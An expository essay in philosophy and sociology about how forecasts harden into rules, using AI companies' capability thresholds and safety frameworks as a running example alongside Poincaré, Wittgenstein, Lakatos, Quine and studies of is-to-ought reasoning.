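# How Predictive Models Become Binding Norms in Institutions

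## Predictions, rules and commitments

A predictive model is a theory, equation, trend or test that people use to say what will happen or what is likely. Many institutions base rules on such models. Radiation regulators estimate how cancer risk rises with dose and set exposure limits partly from that estimate. Legislators who expect larger training runs to produce more dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) attach legal duties to the amount of computation a developer uses. AI companies name abilities that they expect to make a model dangerous, and promise safeguards for any model that has them. In each case a prediction acquires normative force, meaning that it gives people reasons to comply and that those who depart from it face criticism, embarrassment, expense or a legal penalty. Philosophers worked out most of the distinctions needed to follow this change, usually while writing about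 other subjects, such as shopping, promises or physics.

### One sentence, two uses

The sentence "models with this ability are dangerous", where the ability is breaking into computer systems without human help, can serve as a forecast or as part of a rule. If an analyst writes it as a forecast, and developers then release several such models with few precautions and nothing much happens for years, the analyst has made a mistake and should amend the sentence. In a company's safety policy, the same sentence can work as a trigger, so that once tests show a model has the ability, staff must restrict access to it before release. If a manager releases such a model unrestricted, the mistake is the manager's, and removing the sentence from the policy would not correct it.

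Definitions in the field often combine a prediction with an instruction without distinguishing them. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, defines capability thresholds as those "at which specific AI capabilities would pose severe risk and require new mitigations". The phrase "pose severe risk" is a prediction, while "require new mitigations" is an instruction.

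The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe found a simple way to tell such uses apart. In *Intention* (1957) she imagined a man going round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may match word for word, but they differ in what counts as a mistake when a list and the basket disagree. If the shopper's list has butter on it and he has bought margarine, his mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd for him to cross out "butter" and write "margarine". If the detective's list has butter on it, the mistake is in the record. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit". As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) summarises it, the detective removes a mismatch by altering the list and the shopper by altering the contents of the basket.

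When events don't match a model, people's response shows how their institution is using it. They are using it descriptively if they correct the model, and normatively if they correct or blame whoever departed from it. It is useful to look at what people do because many rules are worded as statements of fact.

A single model can both predict what will happen and direct what people do. The philosopher Ruth Millikan gives the example of a bee's dance, which both indicates where nectar is and sends other bees to it. A capability threshold likewise forecasts that an AI model with a certain ability will be dangerous without safeguards, and commits the company to having those safeguards in place. If an AI model has the ability and does no harm even without safeguards, that is evidence against the forecast. Missing safeguards on a model with the ability are evidence that the company hasn't kept its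 commitment. Confusion arises when someone offers evidence that the ability is harmless and is told that the policy requires safeguards.

### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals slid from "is" to "ought" without explaining the step. Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, reads this as a point about logic. In a valid argument nothing of substance can turn up in the conclusion that was missing from the premises. Morality is not special in this respect: by the same reasoning, Pigden observes, nobody can derive a substantive conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that leave hedgehogs out. Here is the gap in an argument about AI:

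1. Any model that passes this test can carry out damaging cyberattacks.
2. This model passes the test.
3. Therefore the company ought to restrict access to it.

Even if the premises are well supported, the conclusion does not follow without a further premise about the company's goals or commitments. One could add that the company ought to prevent damaging attacks and that restricting access is the way to prevent them. Alternatively, one could add that the company has committed to restricting access to any model that passes the test and ought to keep its commitments.

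The choice between a goal and a commitment affects whether the reason for the rule survives if the forecast proves wrong. With a goal, the "ought" still depends on the forecast. If models that pass the test turn out to be harmless, restricting them no longer serves the goal, so the reason to restrict them lapses. With a commitment, the argument no longer needs premise 1. The company undertook to restrict any model that passes, and this model passes, so the company must restrict it whether or not the attacks were ever likely. An institution can start with the goal and end with the commitment, and so stop relying on the forecast, without anyone deciding to make that change.

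Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, argued that the bare fact of a commitment can produce an "ought" with no further moral premise. His argument has five steps: Jones utters the words "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars", so he has promised to pay, so he has placed himself under an obligation, so he is under an obligation, so he ought to pay. Between steps, Searle adds only facts about English usage and the circumstances, tautologies, and the condition that other things are equal. He takes that condition to hold unless someone can actually give a reason for thinking the obligation void or overridden. If that is right, people can follow a commitment without defending it, but anyone who wants to depart from it has to justify doing so. For example, an engineer who thinks a company's threshold is misplaced has to make a case against it.

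Thomson and Thomson objected to Searle's argument in 1964 that "other things are equal" is a disguised moral premise. Pigden grants that this spoils Searle's example but thinks a conditional duty survives, which is still a moral conclusion. R. M. Hare's more fundamental objection, which Pigden accepts, is that the facts about a promise show only what Jones ought to do *according to the rules of the promising game*. Similarly, when Magnus Carlsen puts Viswanathan Anand in check, Anand ought to move the king, block the attack or take the attacking piece according to the rules of chess, but this doesn't establish whether anyone ought to be playing chess.

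Searle had drawn a related distinction between questions asked inside an institution ("ought one to keep one's promises?") and questions about it ("ought we to have promising at all?"). Pigden's weaker "ought" explains much about rules built on predictions. If a company has adopted a threshold, releasing an unprotected model is wrong by the company's own rules, and a colleague can point this out without defending any forecast. Perfect compliance would not show whether the company ought to have that threshold, which is a question about the rule.

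### Believing a model and accepting it

People who work under such a rule need not believe the prediction behind it. In *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance*, Dellsén sets out the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance. For Cohen, to believe a claim is to be disposed to feel that it is true. To accept it is to have a policy of including it among one's premises when deciding what to do or think in some context, "whether or not one feels it to be true". Dellsén's example is a defence lawyer who accepts that a client is innocent for the purposes of the legal work but would not have accepted it when deciding whether to take the case, though the lawyer's belief may be the same in both situations.

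A person can choose to accept a claim, as one might adopt a policy of exercising three times a week, but cannot choose to believe it. Acceptance is compatible with serious doubt, but it is still a commitment, so someone who merely happens to act as if a claim were true, or who assumes it briefly to see what follows, has not accepted it. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, adds that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one setting and not in another. A safety team might accept, for release decisions, that a certain test score marks danger, because reopening the question before every release would leave no time for other work. The same people might freely doubt it at a research seminar. Organisations can also accept claims. Townsend (2015), in *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief*, imagines a tobacco company that commits itself,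 for business reasons, to the claim that smoking does not cause cancer.

A person can also accept several claims together without being confident that all of them are true. Dellsén takes two independent claims, each held with a confidence of 0.94. The confidence that both are true is 0.94 × 0.94, or about 0.88. If belief requires 0.9, a person may be entitled to believe each claim but not the pair. With ten such claims, the confidence that all are true is about 0.54. Someone who accepts all ten as the basis of an explanation, however, has to reason from them together and accept what follows. Dellsén argues this for explanations, but it applies in much the same way to staff who apply a rule, since they treat all its premises as given at once. They can do so while recognizing that a premise may be wrong, just as careful historians stand by each claim in a book but concede in the preface that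 some are probably wrong. On Dellsén's account this is consistent, because the historian *accepts* the claims and *believes* that the book contains an error. An institution can take the same attitude to its own rule, which gives it good reason to say in advance how the rule may change.

The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen holds that accepting a scientific theory involves a commitment. In his view, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, a scientist who accepts a theory believes only that it is right about everything observable. The scientist also commits to interpreting new phenomena within the theory's framework, and bets that this will work "without giving up that theory". The reasons for the commitment are partly practical. Several critics replied that acceptance in this sense is the same thing as belief, which would make the position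 incoherent. *Acceptance without Belief* (1990) answers that van Fraassen equates belief with subjective probability, and that his view doesn't require an accepted theory to have a high probability.

Scientists' behaviour gives the idea some support. *Is Scientific Theory-Commitment Doxastic or Practical?* (2003) points out that besides assigning probabilities to theories, scientists espouse some and disparage others in lectures and textbooks, and build research projects on the ones they favour. A laboratory with ten years of projects resting on a theory has reasons to keep that theory that are not evidence for it.

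### The parts of a capability threshold

An AI safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its models. Companies began publishing them in September 2023, and twelve had done so by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic's policy has since reached its third version. A framework is usually expected to describe how the company identifies risks, set thresholds based on risk modelling, specify measures to keep risk acceptable, and settle who decides and who checks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Much of a framework consists of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", which require the company to make a specific response if a model reaches a predefined capability threshold.

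METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes a detailed threshold for models that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on their own. METR wrote the document in the voice of an imaginary developer, and does not present it as a recommendation or claim that it would be enough to make the risks acceptable.

| Piece | METR's example | Fact or choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | How reliably the model solves hacking challenges, graded by the time a median human expert would need | Fact, once someone has chosen the tests |
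| Link from ability to harm | Sophisticated attacks become easier to mount, more frequent and more destructive, and overwhelm existing defences | Fact, in the form of a prediction |
| Cut-off | 50% reliability on challenges that would take the expert eight hours | Choice |
| Required action | Before development, security that stops most attackers from stealing the model; before release, identity checks on users of its advanced hacking abilities | Choice |
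| Procedure for revision | Reassessment at least once a year, and whenever changes could undermine the framework, with a log of changes | Choice |

The measurement is the easiest part to check, because another team can run the tests again. It tends to underestimate a model's ability, since testers may fail to draw out its best performance, so METR's draft requires state-of-the-art methods for doing so. The link from ability to harm is just as factual but much harder to check. It runs from success on set challenges to success against real systems, and from there to large-scale damage. The eight-hour test also leaves out cost. METR's description of the danger covers only attacks that cost about the same as, or less than, hiring human experts for the same work, but a model could pass the test and still be too expensive for any attacker to use.

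The eight-hour cut-off is partly a choice about how much risk to accept, though it looks like a finding because it is a number. Even if researchers knew exactly how much damage to expect from models that can solve four-hour, eight-hour and sixteen-hour challenges, somebody would still have to decide how much damage is too much. The cut-off also stands for the factual claim that a model at this level could mount damaging attacks by itself. So a critic of the figure may mean that eight-hour challenges are a poor sign of real attacks, or that the company is willing to run too much risk. Evidence can settle the first complaint but not how much risk to run. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* asks companies to show by risk modelling that their controls keep the remaining risk below a stated tolerance, and to add a safety margin because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.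 The modelling is empirical, but the company or a regulator must choose the tolerance and the size of the margin.

The required action is a choice, but it rests on separate facts, such as whether identity checks keep attackers out. METR warns that the measures it lists may be insufficient. The revision procedure determines who may reopen any of the other pieces, and on what grounds.

Real frameworks do not always contain all five. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, assesses AI companies' safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks, but these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. Without a quantitative threshold, staff can argue about where the limit was after they have seen the test results.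 Outsiders have to trust the company's own measurements if there is no independent audit. When nobody has clear authority to decide, an employee who comes to doubt the predicted harm may not know whom to persuade.

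## How an empirical claim becomes a rule of inquiry

Scientists also stop testing some of their claims and use them to check other results. If a student's measurements imply that energy has vanished from a sealed flask, the teacher looks for a leak or a misreading rather than doubt the conservation of energy. Yet physicists once had to argue for that law from experiments. Between about 1900 and 1970, several philosophers tried to explain how a claim comes to be treated this way. They disagreed about whether anyone decides to make the change and what would reverse it.

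### Splitting a law in two

In *The Value of Science* (1905), the French mathematician and physicist Henri Poincaré described how scientists turn an empirical law into what he called a principle, which no experiment can contradict. Once experiments have confirmed a law well enough, scientists can either leave it "in the fray", where better measurements will eventually show that it is only approximate, or make it a principle. The original law connects two observable facts, A and B. To make it a principle, scientists put an abstract, "more or less fictitious" third term, C, between them. They make the link between A and C exact by convention, while the link between C and B remains an ordinary law that experiments can still overturn.

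Poincaré's example is the claim that the stars obey Newton's law, by which the pull between two bodies weakens with the square of the distance between them. One can take A to be the positions of the bodies and B their motions. C is gravitation, which nobody observes directly. The claim then splits in two:

1. Gravitation obeys Newton's law.
2. Gravitation is the only force acting on the stars.

Poincaré gives no figures, but suppose astronomers find that when the distance between two bodies doubles, the acceleration falls to 0.26 of its earlier value, where Newton's law predicts 0.25. They could say that gravitation weakens slightly more slowly than Newton thought, with an exponent of about 1.94 instead of 2. Or they could say that gravitation accounts for exactly 0.25 and some other force accounts for the remaining 0.01. In the second case, statement 1 has become a definition of gravitation,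 so no observation can count against it, and they give up statement 2 instead. The two statements together still predict where the stars will be, so observations can still count against the pair.

Splitting a law into a convention and a testable claim makes physics simpler. Real solids bend, and they swell when heated. Instead of writing one enormous law to cover all this, a physicist can use geometry to describe perfectly rigid figures exactly, then add small corrections for heat and elasticity. The same geometry also works for rays of light. But Poincaré thought this method had narrow limits. Édouard Le Roy held that science consists only of conventions, and that "phosphorus melts at 44°" merely defines phosphorus. Poincaré replied that chemists are making a claim that could be false, that any substance with the *other* properties of phosphorus melts at 44°. Scientists can keep splitting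 laws, but some testable statement has to remain or they could predict nothing.

A safety policy could make the same split. A company might define a "dangerous" model as one that solves half of a set of hacking challenges. No later event could then show that such a model was not "dangerous". Whether these models do any damage would still be an open question, but people might forget to ask it.

Poincaré argued that scientists can have reason to give up a principle even if no experiment can contradict it. His example was radium. When Curie put some in a calorimeter, it continuously gave off a considerable amount of heat with no apparent source. One conjecture saved the conservation of energy by supposing that radium collected an unknown radiation that crosses space and passes through every other substance without effect. Poincaré remarked that this was convenient because it would answer all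 future objections as well as Curie's. But physicists had valued the principle because it limited how much energy they could expect to find, and an unlimited supply of hidden energy removed that limit. He concluded that when a principle stops being fruitful, experiment has condemned it even "without contradicting it directly". A rival explanation, that radium was slowly transforming and using up a finite store of energy, kept the principle and its usefulness. It also implied that radium would run out in 1,250 years, which someone could eventually check.

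Poincaré's account imposes few obligations. He says scientists choose between the two attitudes for convenience, though convenience usually leaves them little real freedom. He does describe one duty, using the example of an astronomer who reports that an eclipse happened at nine o'clock, meaning nine by a clock corrected in the usual way. His listeners can complain if he gives the raw reading without warning, but not if he warns them, because he has then stated the same fact in another language. A scientist may therefore abandon a convention at any time, provided he announces it.

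### Hardening without a decision

Poincaré thought that scientists often make principles without noticing. Ludwig Wittgenstein described claims that harden without anyone choosing to fix them. He wrote his notes on the subject between late 1949 and 27 April 1951, two days before he died, and Anscombe and G. H. von Wright published a selection as *On Certainty* in 1969. In the preface to a new edition (2025), P. M. S. Hacker explains that Anscombe took the notes for a self-contained monograph and left out what did not fit. The notes are safer to read as work in progress than as a finished theory.

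In section 94 Wittgenstein says that he did not get his picture of the world by satisfying himself that it was correct. It is "the inherited background" against which he tells true from false. Section 95 compares the propositions describing this picture to the rules of a game that people can learn just by playing. He then uses the image of a river. Some propositions that look like factual claims have hardened and channel others that are still fluid, and over time fluid ones harden and hard ones become fluid (96). He distinguishes the movement of the water from a shift of the riverbed, although there is no sharp division between them (97). People may treat the same proposition at one time as "something to test by experience" and at another as "a rule of testing" (98). The bank is partly rock, which changes imperceptibly or never, and partly sand, which washes away or settles (99).

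Burwood (2023), in *The River-bed of Thoughts and Conceptual Change*, gives the circulation of the blood as an example. William Harvey stated in lecture notes of 1616 that the heartbeat drives the blood continually in a circle. Other physicians contested this, some because nobody had shown that capillaries existed. Today medical schools assume that students know it before they arrive. So many later discoveries are tied to it that a student whose results contradicted it would be told to repeat the work. By contrast, the theory that illness comes from an imbalance of four bodily humours was once a background assumption and is now a historical curiosity.

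Wittgenstein's earlier lectures and notes on mathematics are more specific about how a regularity becomes a rule. He imagines asking people to do a new multiplication in whatever way seems natural, and finding that 90 per cent do it alike. So far this is an experiment. The teacher then declares their answer right and teaches it to everybody, "and now there is a right and wrong. Before there was not." Wittgenstein compares this to sending people across a moor to see which way they walk, and then building the road there. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwig Wittgenstein* quotes his summary: "It is as if we had hardened the empirical proposition into a rule." The rule gives people a standard for judging later cases. It also lets them doubt particular things, because a person who tried to doubt everything would have nothing to test a doubt against.

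The reasons for no longer treating a claim as fixed depend on how firmly it was fixed. If two pebbles and three pebbles sometimes made four and sometimes six, people would stop teaching addition with pebbles. If nearly everything behaved like that, according to the encyclopedia, 2 + 3 = 5 would become pointless but not false. Empirical claims that have hardened into rules are more open to revision. Wittgenstein's example in section 108 was that nobody had ever been on the moon. He wrote that "our whole system of physics forbids us to believe it", since anyone who claimed otherwise would have to explain how the traveller overcame gravity and survived without an atmosphere. The book appeared in 1969, the year of the first moon landing, by which time engineers had used that same physics to solve both problems.

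Wittgenstein's rules bind people more than Poincaré's do. In *Concepts, Conceptual Schemes and Grammar*, Glock (2009) points out that "that colour is called 'blue'" can describe a habit of English speakers, or it can express the norm by which they justify and criticise one another's use of the word. A teacher applies a norm when marking a pupil's answer to 3 × 3 as a mistake, and doesn't need to check how other people answer.

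### Choosing the terms of a test

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis thought that scientists must lay down some rules before they can investigate anything. In *A Pragmatic Conception of the A Priori* (1923), he argued that a priori truths, those that do not depend on experience, are stipulations. They hold whatever happens because they rule out no possible event. John Stuart Mill had imagined a world where a demon adds a fifth object whenever two things meet two others, and supposed that two and two would make five there. Lewis replied that the people in that world would have discovered an extraordinary law of physics, but their arithmetic would be the same as ours.

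His main scientific example comes from Einstein. Lightning strikes a railway line at two places, and someone asks whether the strokes were simultaneous. Nobody can answer until there is a way to tell. Einstein suggests putting an observer halfway between the two places, with mirrors that show both at once. If the observer sees the flashes together, the strokes were simultaneous. But this assumes that light takes equally long to arrive from each side, and checking that would require a way of comparing times at distant places, which is what the test was supposed to provide. Einstein escapes the circle by stipulating that the two travel times are equal, which gives physicists a question that an experiment can answer.

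Physicists would still reject a stipulated definition of simultaneity if it stopped simplifying anything, for example if one stroke were simultaneous with a second, and the second with a third, but the first were not simultaneous with the third. Lewis thought that small anomalies in the behaviour of Mercury, and of starlight passing the edge of the sun, might similarly lead people to abandon space and time as independent categories. No experiment could force them to, because a determined defender of those categories can always suppose an error in the findings or an undiscovered law. The only argument against such a person is that another scheme makes better sense of the same observations.

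Lewis wrote, "I am coerced only by my own need to understand." He called the laws of logic "parliamentary rules", but he left each person to enforce them on himself. He denied that a popular vote or a congress of scientists could settle what is a priori. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis*, he later traced a priori concepts partly to a person's social heritage. That helps explain why people share these concepts, but it does not show that anyone has a duty to others to keep them.

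Rudolf Carnap extended the idea of choice to whole ways of speaking. In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950), he argued that people who want to talk about a new kind of thing first need a "linguistic framework", a way of speaking with its own rules. Within the framework for ordinary physical objects, one can ask whether there is a white piece of paper on the desk and settle the question by looking, because the rules determine which observations count for or against an answer. Whether the world of physical things is itself real is an external question, which Carnap thought had no answer because to be real in the scientific sense is to be an element of the framework. People can sensibly ask only whether to use the framework, which Khan and Tantray, in *Carnap's Internal-External-Metaphysical Debate*, describe as a practical matter.

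Carnap thought frameworks let scientists work without first settling what ultimately exists. In his view, scientists should judge a framework by how efficient, fruitful and simple it is, and they have reason to switch if another does better on those counts. A framework's rules bind people only while they are using it.

### Protecting a theory while it grows

This leaves open how long scientists should keep defending a principle that seems no longer useful. Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher of science, offered a fuller answer in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970). In his account, a research programme has a "hard core" of claims that its members have decided not to give up. For Newton's followers, these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Around the core is a "protective belt" of other assumptions, such as how many planets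 there are or how the telescope works, which members change when an observation conflicts with the theory.

In the 1840s Uranus was straying from its predicted path. Astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated it should be. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, near the sun, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for decades for this planet, which did not exist, and in 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit without it. Protecting Newton's laws from revision had given astronomers time to find Neptune; under a stricter rule, they would have abandoned a very good theory because of Uranus.

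Lakatos thought a programme's record determines when its core can be given up. A programme is progressive while changes to its protective belt predict new facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the changes only explain away results after they arrive. Lakatos thought this set him apart from Poincaré, whose principles he took to be permanently safe, but Poincaré's remarks on radium suggest that their views were closer than Lakatos believed. Lakatos's rule against attacking the core binds scientists as members of a programme, since anyone who attacks the core has left the programme. He allowed that a scientist could reasonably stay with a degenerating programme, as long as he did not deny its poor record.

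### A difference of degree

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), the American philosopher W. V. Quine argued that such accounts have no special class of claims to explain. He pictured a person's beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges. When experience conflicts with the web, people can restore the fit by changing any of several beliefs. They could keep any statement by changing enough of the others, and they could also revise any statement, including the laws of logic. On this view, a principle or a hardened proposition is just a claim near the middle of the web, which people are slow to give up because they would have to change so much else.

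Poincaré, Lewis and Lakatos all agreed that scientists might one day drop the claims they had fixed. The dispute is over whether a fixed claim has a different function while it stays fixed. Hacker, in *A Normative Conception of Necessity*, thinks that it does, and that a view on which propositions differ only in their "degrees of embeddedness" is the opposite of Wittgenstein's. On his reading of Wittgenstein, "red is darker than pink" is a rule for using colour words, not a description of the world. The rule allows people to move from one description to another. If Hacker is right, it makes no sense to ask whether people hold it more firmly than some fact about the planets, because evidence does not confirm a rule, any more than it confirms the offside rule in football.

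Wittgenstein admitted that there is no sharp boundary between rules and empirical propositions. Glock argues that this need not favour Quine, because a blurred boundary can still be usable and what matters is how someone uses a sentence on a particular occasion. A sentence can also change from a rule to an empirical claim, or the reverse. "Acids turn litmus paper red" was a definition until chemists redefined acids as proton donors. It is now a factual statement, true of most acids but not all. Scientists discovered that gold atoms have 79 protons, and this is now part of what "gold" means.

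In *The pragmatic theory of the a priori*, Stump (2017) concedes that Quine's objections may damage the strictly logical function Lewis gave to the a priori, but holds that its function in gaining knowledge survives. Bird (2003) argues in *Carnap's internal and external questions* that Quine left Carnap's central points untouched. Scholars still disagree, however, about whether Quine read Carnap correctly.

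The best reason to think Quine missed something is that how firmly people hold a claim can vary separately from how they use it. Suppose a laboratory decides to discard any reading taken before an instrument has warmed up for twenty minutes. The staff aren't attached to the figure and would accept fifteen if someone made a case for it, but they still don't treat a reading taken after ten minutes as evidence. They are quite certain that their building was standing last year, but they don't judge readings by that. The warm-up rule does seem to be a policy and not a claim, as a follower of Quine could object, but it came from the claim that cold instruments drift, and staff can come to doubt that claim while the policy remains in force.

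Quine's objection is stronger where nobody has laid down a rule. If staff have used a figure for years as both an estimate and a standard, there may be no fact about which it is until they get a contrary result and have to respond to it.

### Obligation and enforcement

In the laboratory, a colleague can object to the ten-minute reading and the director can block its publication. These philosophers say little about either. Poincaré mentions Galileo's dispute with the Inquisition over whether the earth moves. The two sides agreed about the appearances but interpreted them differently, which is why, he says drily, they used methods of discussion "so unscientific". In 1633 the Inquisition made Galileo renounce his view and confined him for the rest of his life. The convenience of a convention does not explain how the Inquisition came to have that power over him.

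Lakatos comes closest to the subject. In a later essay he suggested that journals should reject papers from degenerating programmes and that foundations should refuse to fund those programmes. Researchers who left the favoured core, or stayed with a failing one, would then find it harder to publish and get funding. But he was explaining how to judge a programme, and he did not say what would give an editor the right to enforce that judgement.

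These accounts also don't explain what people owe one another once they have adopted a rule. A physicist who drops a convention may inconvenience only himself, whereas an employee who ignores a company's rule may let down colleagues who relied on it. Margaret Gilbert tries to explain such obligations with her theory of joint commitment, on which people who commit themselves together owe each other conformity. Institutions may also require permission to change a rule. Einstein, then a patent examiner, didn't need anyone's permission to give up absolute simultaneity in 1905. A person inside an institution may be able to show that a rule has stopped being useful. Poincaré, Lewis and Carnap would all accept that as a reason to drop the rule, but the person may still have to follow it until someone with the authority to change it agrees.

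## How forecasts become requirements in organisations

Wittgenstein imagined a teacher who took the answer most people gave to a multiplication and declared it right. Psychologists have found that people often take a similar step without a teacher. When told that most people do something, they tend to think that people should do it. But the effect is small, and researchers have mostly studied it with customs such as giving roses. Any explanation of why a whole industry would organise its work around a forecast must also consider rivals, suppliers and investors.

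### From common to right

Tworek and Cimpian (2016) trace the tendency to see common practices as proper to the way people explain them. Asked why lovers give roses on Valentine's Day, most people will probably think of how beautiful roses are. The actual reason has more to do with businesses needing a flower they could import in bulk in February from countries with milder weather. Facts about a thing itself come to mind more easily than facts about its history, so people rely on them too often in their explanations. Tworek and Cimpian call this the inherence bias. People who think the custom exists because roses are beautiful find it harder to imagine giving another flower than people who know about the import trade. The custom then seems inevitable, and so easily comes to seem proper.

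Five studies with 629 people in all tested the idea. In one, 122 American adults read six factual passages about common habits, such as a report that 94% of Americans eat pizza. They rated on nine-point scales whether each habit was good or should be so. They also rated fifteen inherent explanations, such as that toothpaste contains mint because mint tingles. People who liked these explanations more also approved of the habits more, with a correlation of 0.30. Education, intelligence, political views and belief in a just world did not account for the link. The link is modest, with the two measures sharing about 9% of their variation.

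To check whether some people just approve of everything, Tworek and Cimpian asked 112 adults about both common and uncommon behaviour. Adults with a stronger inherence bias approved more of common behaviour but not of uncommon behaviour, and a preregistered repeat of the study with 168 people found the same difference. The effect was small, though. On a 100-point scale, someone whose bias was one standard deviation above average approved of common behaviour only about 2.5 points more than someone of average bias. The pattern also disappeared when the behaviours differed less in how common they were. Among 80 children aged four to seven, the correlation between the bias and approval was higher, at 0.45.

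Correlations don't show which way the influence runs, so the researchers also changed people's explanations. They gave about half of 267 adults a questionnaire full of strongly worded historical explanations, such as the claim that books and banknotes are rectangular only by accident. The rest read similar statements without explanations. The first group then rated common habits at 5.45 out of 9 and the second at 5.78, a difference of 0.27 standard deviations. In an experiment with 48 children, some facts came with an inherent explanation (brides wear white because white is bright) and others with a historical one (an important queen wore it and everyone copied her). The children's approval averaged 0.74 with inherent explanations and 0.66 with historical ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

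This is fair evidence that explanations have some effect on what people approve of. However, Tworek and Cimpian acknowledge that the adults' questionnaire also makes people less willing to trust their first intuition, and this general wariness could lower approval by itself. There is also little independent confirmation. FORRT's *Why Do People Tend to Infer "Ought" From "Is"?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists only one attempt, at the pizza study. It describes the result as partly replicated but counts it as a success. It lists no attempt to repeat the experiments that changed people's explanations.

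Children infer duties from what a group does, even when the behaviour is trivial and the group is imaginary. In *So It Is, So It Shall Be*, Roberts, Gelman and Ho invented two groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who ate different kinds of berries. Children aged 4 to 13 disapproved of a Hibble who ate the Glerks' berries, though older children disapproved less. *Children's descriptive-to-prescriptive tendency replicates (and varies) cross-culturally* describes a repeat of the study in mainland China. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* reviews similar research on musical tastes, in which children explained their disapproval by saying "that's not allowed". It also cites a survey of adults in 30 European countries, in which people who thought behaviour such as paying cash to avoid tax was common also tended to think it justifiable. The causation could run the other way, since people may assume that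 others share their standards. *Should Individuals Think Like Their Group?* (Roberts, Ho and Gelman, 2021) extended the question from what group members do to what they believe, which is closer to the position of an employee who doubts a model that colleagues accept.

The wording of a claim may matter too. "Models with this ability are dangerous" is a generic statement, which describes a kind of thing without specifying how many of them it applies to. In *The Influence of Generics on Inherent Reasoning*, Guzmán-García and Lafraire (2025) showed 241 French participants statements linking men or women to activities such as fishing and baking. One group read generic statements ("men go fishing"), another read about "most men", and a third read about "some men". All three groups rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that this was normal. The averages were 4.97 for generic statements, 3.75 for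 "most" and 5.49 for "some".

Guzmán-García and Lafraire had predicted that generic statements would score highest. They explain the result for "some" by noting that a few cases are enough to make such a statement true. If so, participants were partly rating whether the statements were true. The French phrase *il est normal que* can also mean either that something is usual or that it is proper. Participants' justifications are easier to interpret. After generic statements, 24% appealed to the nature of the activity or of men and women, against 15% after "most" and 18% after "some".

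The participants in these studies had no budget, no manager and nothing to lose by disapproving, so the studies are weak evidence about institutions. They do suggest why a rule might meet less criticism once people have forgotten where it came from. Someone who remembers a committee choosing an eight-hour cut-off over four or sixteen can easily imagine another figure, but a new employee who knows only that "eight-hour models are dangerous" may assume the number follows from the nature of the models. No one seems to have tested this. The experiments also deal with what people already do, whereas a forecast is about the future.

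### From promise to requirement

Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, studied how statements about the future direct technical work. His central claim is that "promises are converted into requirements". He followed this at three levels: a research project at the chemical company Akzo, the growth of a field around membrane technology, and the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. He returned to the subject in a chapter called *Forceful Futures* (2000). The cycle he describes runs roughly like this:

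1. Engineers or managers say that a technology could do something valuable.
2. Funders, companies or governments take the possibility seriously and put it on their agendas.
3. They turn it into specifications, deadlines and budgets, so that engineers now have to achieve what someone had said was possible.
4. The project gets money and some protection from critics, because its backers judge it by what it is supposed to achieve later.
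5. The engineers' results support new promises, while any shortfall becomes a problem for them to solve.

By the third step, people no longer treat the promise as a description to check against events. They can reach that point without thinking the technology is good or even likely to succeed, as long as they fear that a rival will succeed with it. In 1986 Japan proposed its high-definition television system as a world standard. Even if European governments and manufacturers doubted that viewers wanted sharper pictures, they could still worry about what would happen to their electronics industry if viewers did. They began developing a European system and gave up on its analogue standard in 1993, as American engineers were showing that digital television was practical.

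Joly and Le Renard (2021) likewise write that promises make a new technology appear "as a necessity". They think promises that rest on the idea that new technologies must replace old ones cause many problems, and they would rather people based their hopes on collective experiments.

Van Lente's cases show how promises become requirements better than they show how often they do. Many promises attract no money, and a researcher who starts with successful fields and international races will find few of them. The cycle also explains why people start work on a promise better than it explains why they keep following a rule after losing interest in the promise behind it.

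### Rules kept for legitimacy

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave the most influential explanation of why organisations adopt so many procedures that may do nothing for their work. They described how both obligations and facts "come to take on a rulelike status in social thought and action". People then treat a procedure as the rational way to do something, whether or not anybody has checked its results. Meyer and Rowan called such procedures myths, though a myth in their sense may work well.

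An organisation that follows these procedures looks competent, which helps it attract investors, customers and staff. One that doesn't may look negligent even if it does better work. Their example closest to predictive models is a company that employs economists to produce statistical forecasts. Perhaps no one reads, understands or believes the forecasts, but they make the company's plans look sound to investors. If a plan fails, managers can use the forecasts to show that they decided prudently. The company has accepted the forecasts, in Cohen's sense, even if no one believes them.

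A procedure kept for legitimacy will often get in the way of the work. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations cope by "decoupling", which means letting what they actually do differ from what they officially do. Organisations also avoid close inspection, because it would document the difference. Meyer and Rowan write that hospitals treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information about cure rates. If they are right, a model that an organisation keeps for legitimacy is hard to correct, because the organisation has reason not to collect evidence that would show the model was wrong.

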